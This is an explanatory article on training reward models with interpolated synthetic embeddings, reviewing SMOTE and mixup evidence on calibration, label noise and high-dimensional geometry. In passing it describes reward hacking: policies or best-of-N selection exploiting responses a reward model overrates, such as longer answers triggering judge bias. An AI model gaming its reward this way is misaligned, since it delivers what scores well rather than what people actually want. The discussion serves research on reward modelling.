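# Off-manifold synthetic examples in reward model training: regularizer or hidden label noise

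## What is a reward model, and what is an off-manifold synthetic example?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers train it on judgments by humans or other AI systems of which response is better, then use its scores to train the language model that writes the responses. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

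Comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers enlarge a small set with synthetic examples. One cheap method does this without generating text. A network represents every response internally as a list of numbers, and simple arithmetic on two such lists produces a third. Nobody wrote a response that corresponds to the third list, and no judge compared it with anything, but it can be used in training like the others. If it lies far from any list that a real response would produce, it is an off-manifold synthetic example. Researchers have trained classifiers on synthetic points since 2002, with mixed results. The practice is recent for reward models, and there have been few experiments.

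### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions can change, and the judge preferred that answer. The dataset records only this preference, not a grade for either response.

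To get from verdicts to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(\text{preferred beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.693.

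For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.31 in this case and 0.05 once the prediction reaches 0.95. Because the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, a model that already ranks all its training pairs correctly can keep lowering its loss by widening the score gaps, which is one way it can become overconfident.

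Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss, because only the difference between scores matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same main title as the survey, notes that adding one constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Since judges compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores of 5 for a poem and 2 for tax advice therefore don't show which response is better of its kind.

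### Embeddings and reward heads

A reward model does not score text directly. It first turns the prompt and response into an embedding, or feature vector, usually the hidden state (the network's internal values) at the last token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Liu and colleagues list typical lengths, from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. A small final component, the reward head, maps the embedding $h$ to the score. The commonest head is linear:

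$$r = w^\top h + b$$

The weight vector $w$ is a single direction in embedding space, and the score is how far the embedding reaches along it. Nadaf (2026) therefore builds every tool in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, around $w$. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released reward model, $w$ has 4,096 coordinates. Liu and colleagues point out that because the constant $b$ cancels in every comparison, fitting a linear head on fixed embeddings is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' embeddings.

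The backbone, the large network beneath the head, may or may not change during training. The reward models in *CRISP* (2026) have a backbone and a linear head that were fine-tuned together. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, uses a frozen Llama-3.2-1B as the backbone and trains a head with one hidden layer and about a million weights. After training on 8,000 pairs, this model ranked only 60 to 61% of those same pairs correctly. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) first adapts the backbone, then freezes it and fits linear heads to a long vector joined from six layers.

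Whether the backbone is frozen matters a good deal for synthetic embeddings. A frozen backbone gives each response one fixed vector, so a developer can compute the vectors once and mix them with almost no further computation. LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), works this way and trains a small head partly on preference pairs that never existed as text. If the backbone is still training, all the embeddings change at every step, so a synthetic vector made at the start is soon based on positions where the real responses no longer are.

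### How a score steers a language model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from a language model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). Only the ranking matters, so doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change the choice. A larger N gives more chances to find a good response, but also more chances to find a bad one that the reward model overrates. Sriraman and Block note that this problem, generally called reward hacking, does occur for large N.

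Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Now the size of the scores matters as well as their order, since doubling all of them has the same effect as halving the penalty weight $\beta$. An unknown constant for each prompt still doesn't affect the solution, because it adds the same amount to every response's score. Best-of-n selection is closely related to this method. *Test-time reward-guided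 alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n selection approaches the solution of the same penalized problem in the limit.

### Where real responses live

Any city's position on Earth can be described by three coordinates in space. Averaging the coordinates of Lima and Tokyo gives a point deep underground. Asking for the population or climate at that point makes no sense, because those questions apply only to places on the surface.

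Machine learning researchers call the corresponding part of feature space the data manifold. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) defines it as the set of valid examples within the larger space of all vectors. The labeling function gives every point on the manifold a true label and is undefined everywhere else.

For language models, the globe comparison is nearly literal. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) that virtually all widely used models end with a normalization step, which rescales the hidden state to a fixed length and so places it on a sphere. Learned weights then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. A tiny constant in the formula, which prevents division by zero, pulls the points inward, but by a negligible amount in large models. *Stability of Transformers under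 Layer Normalization* (2025) contains proofs for both common kinds of normalization.

A toy case with two coordinates shows the consequence. Let the Ramaphosa answer have the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the Zuma answer (0.8, −0.6), both of length 1. Their average is (0.7, 0.1), which has length 0.71. No response can produce that vector, because the last step of the network rescales every embedding to length 1. In general, the average of two length-1 vectors with cosine similarity $c$ has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, so it is about 0.25% shorter than the originals when their similarity is 0.99 and 29% shorter when they are at right angles. This argument covers last-token embeddings taken after normalization, but some reward models use other features. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* includes averages over all the tokens of an answer, which need not lie on a sphere even for real text.

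The reward head can still score the average. With $w$ = (1.04, 0.72) and $b$ = 0, the two real answers score 1.2 and 0.4, and the average scores 0.8, exactly halfway between them. A linear head always scores the average halfway, but a head with a hidden layer could give it almost any score without changing the other two.

Rescaling the average to length 1 gives roughly (0.99, 0.14), which is on the sphere but is not necessarily the embedding of any text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost surely end in different last-token states. With a finite vocabulary and a limit on length, there are only finitely many texts, so nearly every point on the sphere is a vector that no text produces. Requiring a synthetic vector to match a text's embedding exactly is therefore too strict a test, since practically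 all synthetic vectors would fail it. The test should be distance from real embeddings, because a point very close to them probably behaves like them, while a point far from all of them has no nearby example to support its label.

A response can also be far from the training data without being off the manifold. If a policy starts writing in a style that no judge ever saw, its responses are still real text with real embeddings, and a judge could assess the true quality of each one.

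The same problem arises in interpretability research, where researchers edit hidden states to find out what they encode. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common editing methods often push vectors outside the natural distribution. The paper calls this harmless when the change does not affect later layers, and pernicious when it activates pathways that natural inputs do not. In a trained linear head, a shift orthogonal to $w$ is harmless because it does not change the score. During training, however, the gradient for $w$ is proportional to the whole difference between two embeddings, including the part that previously had no effect on the score. An artificial component of a synthetic vector can therefore acquire weight simply because it was in the training set.

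### Two recipes for new points

In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) tried to help classifiers recognize rare classes, such as calcifications in mammograms, which made up 260 of 11,183 examples in one of their datasets. Copying the rare examples made decision trees carve out tiny regions around each one, so they instead placed new examples on the line segments between rare examples and their nearest rare neighbors. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) averaged random pairs from the whole training set, including their labels, to stop large networks from memorizing their data and behaving erratically between training examples.

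| | SMOTE | mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | a rare example and one of its nearest rare neighbors (five in the original) | any two training examples |
| New point | $x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i)$ | $\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$ |
| Weight | $\lambda$ uniform between 0 and 1 | $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution |
| Label | the rare class, with full certainty | $\tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$ |

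The SMOTE formula uses the notation of the survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026). (The original SMOTE text describes points on a segment, but its pseudocode draws a new random number for each coordinate, which would scatter them over a box.) Chawla and colleagues illustrate SMOTE with the points (6, 4) and (4, 3). With $\lambda$ set to one half, both SMOTE and mixup give (5, 3.5). In SMOTE, both parents belong to the rare class, and the new point counts as a full member of it. In mixup, if one parent is rare and the other common, the new point gets the label "half rare, half common."

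Neither recipe was designed for preference pairs. Averaging the scores of responses to two different prompts makes little sense, because each prompt adds its own arbitrary constant to the scores. Averaging whole pairs avoids this problem. If the two preferred embeddings and the two rejected embeddings are mixed with the same weights, the constants cancel in the difference between the scores. It is still unclear which response in the mixed pair should be labeled as preferred, and how certain that label should be.

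### Calibration, regularization and two kinds of error

A Bradley-Terry reward model implies a probability that one response in a pair will be preferred to the other, which can be checked against judges' decisions. The model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the favored response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. It groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed win rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower values are better for both measures.

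Expected calibration error and Brier score can disagree. Suppose a model assigns its preferred response a 90% chance of being better in 50 pairs and is right in 40, then assigns 60% in another 50 and is right in 30. Its expected calibration error is 0.05 and its Brier score is 0.205. A second model prefers the same responses but assigns 70% in every pair. Because it is right in 70 of the 100 pairs, its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.21, because it no longer separates easy pairs from hard ones. Better calibration also doesn't necessarily improve selection. Dividing all scores by two changes the probabilities and may well correct overconfidence, but it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-n selection returns the same responses.

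Guo and colleagues define a regularizer broadly, as any technique that shrinks the set of functions a model can learn. The textbook example is penalizing large weights. They also classify mixup as a regularizer, though an unusual one because it constrains the model off the data manifold, where the original labels don't constrain it.

Label noise means training labels that differ from the truth. Errors are random if they don't depend on the input once the true value is known, as when a judge hits the wrong button in one comparison out of ten. They are systematic if they recur whenever the input has some property, as when judges favor longer answers regardless of content. In the running example, the true difference is 0.8. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers the better answer's win rate from 0.69 to 0.65, and a model fitted to plenty of such data would learn a difference of 0.63, which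 is too small but has the right sign. If the judges' bias instead adds one point to the longer answer, and that answer is the worse one, the model learns a difference of −0.2, which reverses the ranking. More data from the same judges would make this estimate more precise without correcting the ranking. A systematic overestimate is exploitable if a policy can learn to trigger it, for instance by writing longer answers.

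Synthetic points can introduce label noise even when no judge makes a mistake. Chawla and colleagues encountered this in a dataset from a simulation of a can being crushed. Interpolation could create points beneath the can's surface, outside the region the rare class was meant to mark, so they used less interpolation on that dataset. With text, a developer who doubts a human label can show the two responses to a second judge, but a synthetic embedding has no response to show, so this check can't find errors in its label.

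Suppose, then, that a developer adds synthetic vectors $z$ to the training set, each with a label $t$ that comes from a formula. Training now minimizes

$$L_{\text{real}}(f) + \gamma \sum_{z} \ell\big(f(z), t\big)$$

where $f$ is the reward head, $\ell$ the loss on one synthetic example and $\gamma$ the weight on the synthetic part. (For synthetic pairs, read $z$ as a pair of vectors and $f(z)$ as their score difference.) Each added term is a constraint at a place where there are no data. The score at $z$ has no importance in itself, since no response will ever land there. But the same weights score everything, so a constraint at $z$ also moves the scores of real responses, including ones that no judge has compared. That may smooth out accidents of a small sample. It may also teach the model something false, and because one formula produced all the labels, the falsehood is likely to be systematic.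 Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning then search real text for high scores. The question is under what conditions the added terms bring the scores of real responses closer to their true values, and, where they do the opposite, whether that search will find the responses they have overrated.

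## Does oversampling a rare class with SMOTE improve a classifier, and what does it do to its probabilities?

For more than twenty years, researchers have used SMOTE to create synthetic feature vectors for classifying rare events. Adding these vectors usually makes a classifier catch more rare cases but also raise more false alarms. With a strong learning algorithm, the classifier seldom gets better at telling the two classes apart, and its probabilities for the rare class tend to be too high. SMOTE helps weaker algorithms more often.

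### Six decisions behind one formula

SMOTE's formula for a new point, $x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i)$, doesn't specify several choices, such as which rare example to start from and which neighbor to move toward. Intharah and colleagues identified six such decisions and categorized SMOTE and 36 of its variants by which decisions they change.

| Decision | SMOTE's choice | Example of a different choice | Methods that change it |
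|---|---|---|---|
| Seed: which rare example to start from | all, with equal weight | only those near the border with the common class | 24 |
| Amount: how many new points per seed | the same for all | more where common examples surround the seed | 21 |
| Neighbor: which partner to move toward | any of the five nearest rare examples | only partners in the same cluster | 22 |
| Placement: where the new point lands | anywhere on the segment | inside a ball around the seed | 13 |
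| Filtering: what to remove afterwards | nothing | examples whose neighbors mostly belong to the other class | 12 |
| Place in the pipeline: when to generate | once, before training | again in every round of training | 8 |

None of the six concerns the label, which is always the rare class.

Plain SMOTE can stand for at least the simpler of its variants. Intharah and colleagues reran nine of these on 42 tasks with two strong learners, and no variant's median difference from SMOTE exceeded 0.002 on either of two standard measures of ranking. In published comparisons with a winner, the proposed method beats plain SMOTE 79.0% of the time, and 68 of 69 method papers rank their own method best overall. But in about half of the 71 empirical studies, the researchers chose settings by looking at results on the evaluation data. Variants published since 2018 also change 3.6 design decisions on average,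 so a gain is hard to trace to any one of them.

### What the classifier gains

Intharah and colleagues made the more basic comparison, between SMOTE and no resampling. They trained six kinds of classifier on each of 106 two-class datasets, giving 636 dataset-classifier pairs. They resampled only the training data and tested on held-out cases in their original proportions.

| Measure | What it captures | Pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
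|---|---|---|
| G-mean | square root of the share of rare cases caught times the share of common cases correctly cleared | 83.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of the share of rare cases caught and the share of alarms that are correct | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | chance that a random rare case scores higher than a random common one | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the threshold drops to catch more rare cases | 34.3% |

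SMOTE also raised the Brier score, meaning that it made the probabilities worse, in 470 of the 636 pairs.

G-mean and F1 depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a case as rare. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC depend only on the order of the scores. SMOTE's gains are mostly in G-mean and F1, and a constructed example shows how these can rise without better discrimination. Suppose 1% of cases are rare, and a single measurement follows a normal distribution in each class, with the means two standard deviations apart. With a threshold of 0.5, a perfectly fitted classifier correctly identifies 10% of the rare cases and 99.95% of the common ones, for a G-mean of 0.31. When trained on equal numbers of both classes, it correctly identifies 84% of each, for a G-mean of 0.84, but only 5% of the cases it flags are rare. ROC-AUC is 0.92 both times, because the classifier still ranks every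 case by the same measurement.

Some of SMOTE's good reputation comes from developers mistakenly oversampling before they split the data. Synthetic points made from test cases then end up in the training set and inflate the results. Intharah and colleagues read 110 randomly selected applications in full and found this mistake in 46 of them.

### Strong learners, weak learners and cheaper remedies

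The strong learners in the benchmark were random forests, which average the predictions of decision trees grown on random samples of the data, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. For both, Intharah and colleagues found no significant difference in ROC-AUC between SMOTE and no resampling. Without SMOTE, the Brier score was lower by a median of 0.003 for the forest and 0.002 for boosting, and the forest's PR-AUC was higher by 0.006.

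Two alternatives to SMOTE need no synthetic data. Tuning the decision threshold on the training data, without changing the classifier, beat SMOTE on G-mean by 0.039 with the forest and 0.040 with boosting. Class weighting, which makes errors on rare cases count for more in the loss, did not differ significantly from SMOTE in ROC-AUC, PR-AUC, G-mean or Brier score.

SMOTE did more damage to TabPFN-3.5. This tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, and it predicts labels for a new table in one pass from that table's training rows. On 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, and raised its Brier score by 0.012. Intharah and colleagues summarize 2026 experiments by McDowell and colleagues on an earlier version, in which moving the threshold gave the best results on two-class tasks, ahead of several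 kinds of resampling.

The best evidence for SMOTE is a 2019 benchmark by Kovács. Intharah and colleagues report that Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four learners (nearest neighbors, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network). On average, SMOTE beat no resampling for every learner and on every score. Mean ROC-AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the tree. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a change of threshold can't explain these gains, and interpolated points can improve the ranking itself, at least on average. The best of the 85 methods improved on plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009.

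Kovács's comparison included no strong ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. In 2022, Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested strong learners as well and concluded that balancing helps weak learners but not strong ones. Weak learners may benefit because a single tree can prune away the rules for a small class, and a nearest-neighbor classifier uses the same neighborhoods that SMOTE fills in. The Kovács averages are also compatible with the newer benchmark's near-even split on ROC-AUC, because a few large gains can raise a mean without changing which method scores higher on most datasets.

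The evidence against using SMOTE with strong learners is also inconclusive. On the 42 tasks, SMOTE raised gradient boosting's PR-AUC by more than 0.01 over no resampling in 10 of 30 groups of related datasets, and lowered it by more than 0.01 in 5. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested a random forest and gradient boosting on five datasets and found a higher average ROC-AUC with SMOTE (0.867) than without it (0.850). A developer who needs only a ranking may have reason to try SMOTE on their own data.

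### Why the probabilities come out too high

The usual explanation is prior shift: the rare class is more common in the training data than in the population. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rare class in the population. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with features $x$ belongs to it are

$$\frac{P(\text{rare}\mid x)}{P(\text{common}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{rare})}{p(x\mid \text{common})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

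The first factor is how likely the features are in the rare class relative to the common class. The second is the odds of the rare class, ignoring the features. Copying rare examples at random leaves the first factor unchanged but raises the second. If the rare class is 1% of the population, the second factor should be 1/99. In a balanced training set it is 1, so a classifier that fits this set well gives odds 99 times too high.

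A prediction of 0.5 means odds of 1, but the true odds are 1/99, a probability of 0.01. A prediction of 0.9 means odds of 9, so the true odds are 9/99, a probability of about 0.08. The true probability reaches 0.5 only when the prediction is 0.99.

When both class shares are known, undoing the shift takes one line. With $\pi'$ for the share of the rare class in the training set, the corrected probability is

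$$p_{\text{corr}} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,s}, \qquad r=\frac{\pi}{\pi'}, \quad s=\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi'}$$

On the log-odds scale, this correction subtracts the same constant from every prediction, here log 99, or about 4.6. The order of the cases therefore stays the same, and so does ROC-AUC. A threshold of 0.5 after balancing is equivalent to a threshold of 0.01 without balancing, so moving the threshold can replace resampling. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* (Piccininni et al., 2024) proposes a correction of this kind for random duplication and for undersampling, the random removal of common examples. In its simulations and in data from the International Stroke Trial, uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, and the corrected ones generally did better.

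Class weights also cause prior shift, because giving each rare example a weight of 99 in the loss function is the same as including it 99 times. Combining class weights with SMOTE can apply the shift twice. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* warns that this combination can distort probabilities. In that study, 9.3% of patients died, and at that rate balancing the classes inflates the odds about 9.8 times. If a developer balanced the data and then also applied weights based on the original frequencies, the inflation could reach 95 times.

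### What the clinical studies found

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from medicine, because doctors often act on the probability itself. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,000 training sets in each, and fitted logistic regression after SMOTE, duplication, undersampling or no correction. Its main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant one would add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. The intercept is zero for a model with no overall bias and negative for one that overestimates.

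If resampling only shifted the prior, the calibration intercept would be −4.6 when 1% of patients have the event, −2.2 at 10% and −0.85 at 30%. The median intercepts after resampling were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, respectively. Without resampling, they stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. Resampling never raised the median ROC-AUC.

The same paper has a case study of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumors, a fifth of them malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected logistic model caught 31% of the malignant tumors and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumors in the training data, had about the same effect as resampling, with the models catching 69 to 75% of the malignant tumors and correctly classifying 74 to 78% of the benign ones. But the resampled models overestimated the risk so much that, if doctors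 had operated or referred patients at a predicted risk of 30% or more, the net benefit would have been negative, meaning worse than treating nobody.

More flexible methods than logistic regression might have behaved differently, so Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and boosting, in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each, varying the sample size, the number of predictors and the share of events (50%, 20% or 2%). In every scenario, models without a correction were calibrated as well as or better than models with one, and the resampled models typically overestimated risk.

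In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models on ten datasets covering 605,842 real patients, changing only the class balance. The median change in ROC-AUC was −0.01 with SMOTE and −0.002 with duplication. Brier scores rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. In *Impact of random oversampling and random undersampling*, Yang, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in observational health data without synthetic points. Their full results, published in 2024, cover 1,566 models from four databases. According to a summary by Intharah and colleagues, resampling generally did not raise ROC-AUC and led to overestimated risks.

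Two other re-evaluations from 2026 agree, according to Intharah and colleagues. Roesler and colleagues used records of more than 1.8 million surgical patients and found the highest net benefit when they trained on the natural class frequencies. Sirikul and colleagues used data from a large clinical trial.

Some studies found that oversampling did not harm calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched PubMed for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling, and found 14. Judging by titles and abstracts, they counted 9 that reported worse calibration after oversampling, 4 that reported no harm and 1 that reported mixed effects. *Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Emergency Department Based on Machine Learning* reports better calibration at higher balancing ratios, but it varied a matching ratio between patients with and without the event, which doesn't test interpolation.

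A study may find SMOTE harmless because its classes are only mildly imbalanced. In a diabetes dataset that Andersen and colleagues used, 35% of the women had the disease, so balancing the classes inflates the odds less than twofold. SMOTE raised a logistic model's Brier score only from 0.158 to 0.166.

Another possible reason is the learner. One of Liu's datasets has 34 rare examples among 2,417, so if balancing the classes caused only a prior shift, it should multiply the predicted odds of the rare class by about 70. Yet duplicating the rare examples raised the expected calibration error only from 0.008 to 0.010, while SMOTE raised it to 0.019 and undersampling to 0.395. Deep trees probably enclose each rare example and its copies in a tiny region and hardly change their predictions elsewhere, much as Chawla and colleagues observed when they designed SMOTE. Undersampling leaves too few common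 examples to keep those regions small. If that is right, it could also explain why tuned thresholds beat SMOTE on G-mean with tree ensembles, since SMOTE would have moved the predictions by less than the full prior shift.

Liu instead attributes the undersampling result largely to the small training set of about 50 examples, because a balanced random subsample of the same size gave nearly the same error, 0.397. But that subsample is also undersampled, so the comparison can't separate the effect of small size from the effect of prior shift.

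### When recalibration works

Recalibration means learning a correction to the predicted probabilities from cases with the natural class frequencies. The simplest kind adds one constant to all the log-odds, which is the exact correction when only the class frequencies have changed (pure prior shift). Platt scaling also multiplies them by a factor, so it can correct predictions that are too extreme. Isotonic regression allows any correction that never reverses the order of two predictions.

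The simplest recalibration, a constant shift, brought nearly all the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' study. Carriero and colleagues found that it did not always correct the probabilities, even though they fitted the constant on the same validation data they tested on. The remaining error can't have been a constant shift. It could be overfitting or a distortion that the synthetic points introduced.

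Liu had good results with the more flexible recalibration methods. Averaged over five datasets and two tree ensembles, expected calibration error was 0.052 without resampling and 0.061 with SMOTE. Recalibrating the SMOTE models reduced it to 0.021 with Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression. But Liu didn't recalibrate the models trained without resampling, which might have improved just as much, so these results aren't evidence that SMOTE is better than using the original data.

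The formula for prior shift failed in the same experiments. Applied to gradient boosting after SMOTE, it barely changed the average calibration error (0.090 before, 0.096 after), and on a dataset of adult incomes it raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that interpolation had changed the distribution of the rare class's features, which the formula assumes stays the same. The results with duplication suggest another explanation. If oversampling inflates a tree ensemble's odds by less than the formula assumes, the formula divides them by too much and makes them too low, whether the extra examples are synthetic or copies. Liu did not test the formula after plain duplication, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

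### Wrong frequencies or wrong places

SMOTE makes the rare class more frequent, as duplication does, but it also adds synthetic examples where none have been observed. Comparing SMOTE with duplication at the same class ratio isolates the effect of where those examples are placed. In separate studies, van den Goorbergh, Carriero, Andersen, Liu, Intharah and their colleagues included both methods. Yang and colleagues and Piccininni and colleagues used only real examples, so synthetic examples can't explain the damage they found.

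The most informative number is the calibration slope, the factor by which the predicted log-odds would have to be multiplied to correct their spread. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. Prior shift alone changes the intercept but not the slope. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found median slopes below 1 with SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, with duplication. Andersen and colleagues' published results for each model allow the same comparison on real patients. The "predicted" column below shows how prior shift alone would affect a previously unbiased model.

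| Task, share of events and learner | Intercept: predicted | Intercept: duplication | Intercept: SMOTE | Slope: original | Slope: duplication | Slope: SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, 11.1%, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.05 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Self-reported diabetes, 13.9%, neural network | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0%, AutoGluon (automated model selection) | −3.18 | −1.36 | −2.04 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
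| Elevated ketones, 21.6%, TabPFN | −1.29 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

With either method, the logistic model behaves almost exactly as prior shift predicts. In the neural network, duplication shifts the intercept and barely affects the slope, whereas SMOTE also makes the predictions much too extreme. After SMOTE, TabPFN's log-odds are about twice as large as they should be, but it has almost no average bias, so someone who checked only the intercept would think it was well calibrated. The slope was lower after SMOTE than after duplication in 13 of the study's 15 models.

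Rescaling a model's probabilities can correct a bad calibration slope, but it can't fix a poor ranking of cases. ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, fell for undiagnosed diabetes with AutoGluon from 0.84 to 0.82 after duplication and to 0.73 after SMOTE. The predictors in that dataset include sex, ethnicity and smoking, and interpolating between two people's codes for these features can produce values that no person has. Andersen and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of harm but didn't test it. Across the 15 models, ROC-AUC was lower with SMOTE than with duplication in 8, equal in 5 and higher in 2.

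This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, duplication and SMOTE had about the same Brier scores with both tree ensembles, and duplication's ROC-AUC was 0.004 lower with gradient boosting. Liu measured an average calibration error of 0.064 with duplication and 0.061 with SMOTE. So false locations don't always do harm, and the benefit of the variety that SMOTE adds sometimes seems to outweigh the harm.

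Duplication is also an imperfect control, because a flexible model can overfit to repeated copies. The difference between SMOTE and duplication therefore combines any harm from misplaced synthetic points with any benefit from less repetition. A cleaner experiment would add SMOTE's points and then scale down the weight of the whole rare class to its original total. This would preserve the class frequencies, so any remaining change in calibration would come from the points themselves. The studies above rebalanced the classes instead.

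Researchers can also check where synthetic points fall without training a classifier. Hassanat and colleagues hid some of the common examples, oversampled the rare class using the remaining data, and looked at which real example was closest to each new point. According to a survey by Intharah and colleagues, the closest was often a hidden common example. Only 6 of the 71 studies in the survey examined the resampled data directly.

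Nearly all of this evidence comes from small tabular datasets. In the surveyed papers, half of the dataset entries that state a size have nine features or fewer, while a reward model's embedding can have thousands of dimensions. This difference matters because how closely interpolated points resemble real ones depends on the dimension. Intharah and colleagues tested five datasets with at least 100 features, again with six learners. SMOTE did better than no resampling on G-mean in 24 of the 30 dataset-learner pairs, but on PR-AUC in only 9, and it worsened the Brier score in 20.

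## How far do interpolated points fall from the real distribution as dimension grows?

With few features, neighbors are close together and the points between them look real. As the number of features grows, even the nearest neighbors are far apart, and the points between them fall too close to the center of the class. In the extreme case, a synthetic class has only two thirds of the variance of the real one. It is uncertain how close embeddings come to that case, because researchers have measured their geometry only indirectly.

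### Why a third of the variance disappears

Take two independent examples $x$ and $x'$ of the same class, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The synthetic point is $z = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda x'$. For any fixed $\lambda$ its mean is $\mu$, and because the parents are independent, their covariances add with squared weights:

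$$\mathrm{Cov}(z \mid \lambda) = \big[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\big]\,\Sigma$$

The factor $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$ is 1 at either end of the segment and 1/2 in the middle. When $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, each square averages 1/3, so the covariance of the synthetic points is $\tfrac{2}{3}\Sigma$.

Interpolated points vary less than real ones. A single point can't reveal this when there is only one feature, because values near the mean are common, but the effect adds up over many features. With 4,096 independent features, each with variance 1, real points lie about 64 units from the center, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The midpoint of two real points lies about 45 units from the center, and a synthetic point anywhere in the middle 90% of the segment between them is more than four standard deviations closer to the center than a typical real point. A classifier could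 therefore tell nearly all synthetic points from real ones by their distance from the center alone. Correlated features make the two groups harder to separate this way, but the loss of variance is the same.

SMOTE doesn't pair examples at random, though. It picks near neighbors, and for any pair

$$\|z-\mu\|^2 = (1-\lambda)\|x-\mu\|^2 + \lambda\|x'-\mu\|^2 - \lambda(1-\lambda)\|x-x'\|^2$$

The factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ averages 1/6. So if the neighbors are as spread out as the seeds, interpolation reduces the class's total variance (the sum of the variances of all features) by one sixth of the mean squared distance between parents. For independent pairs, that mean squared distance is twice the total variance, so the loss is again one third of the total variance, but for close neighbors it is tiny.

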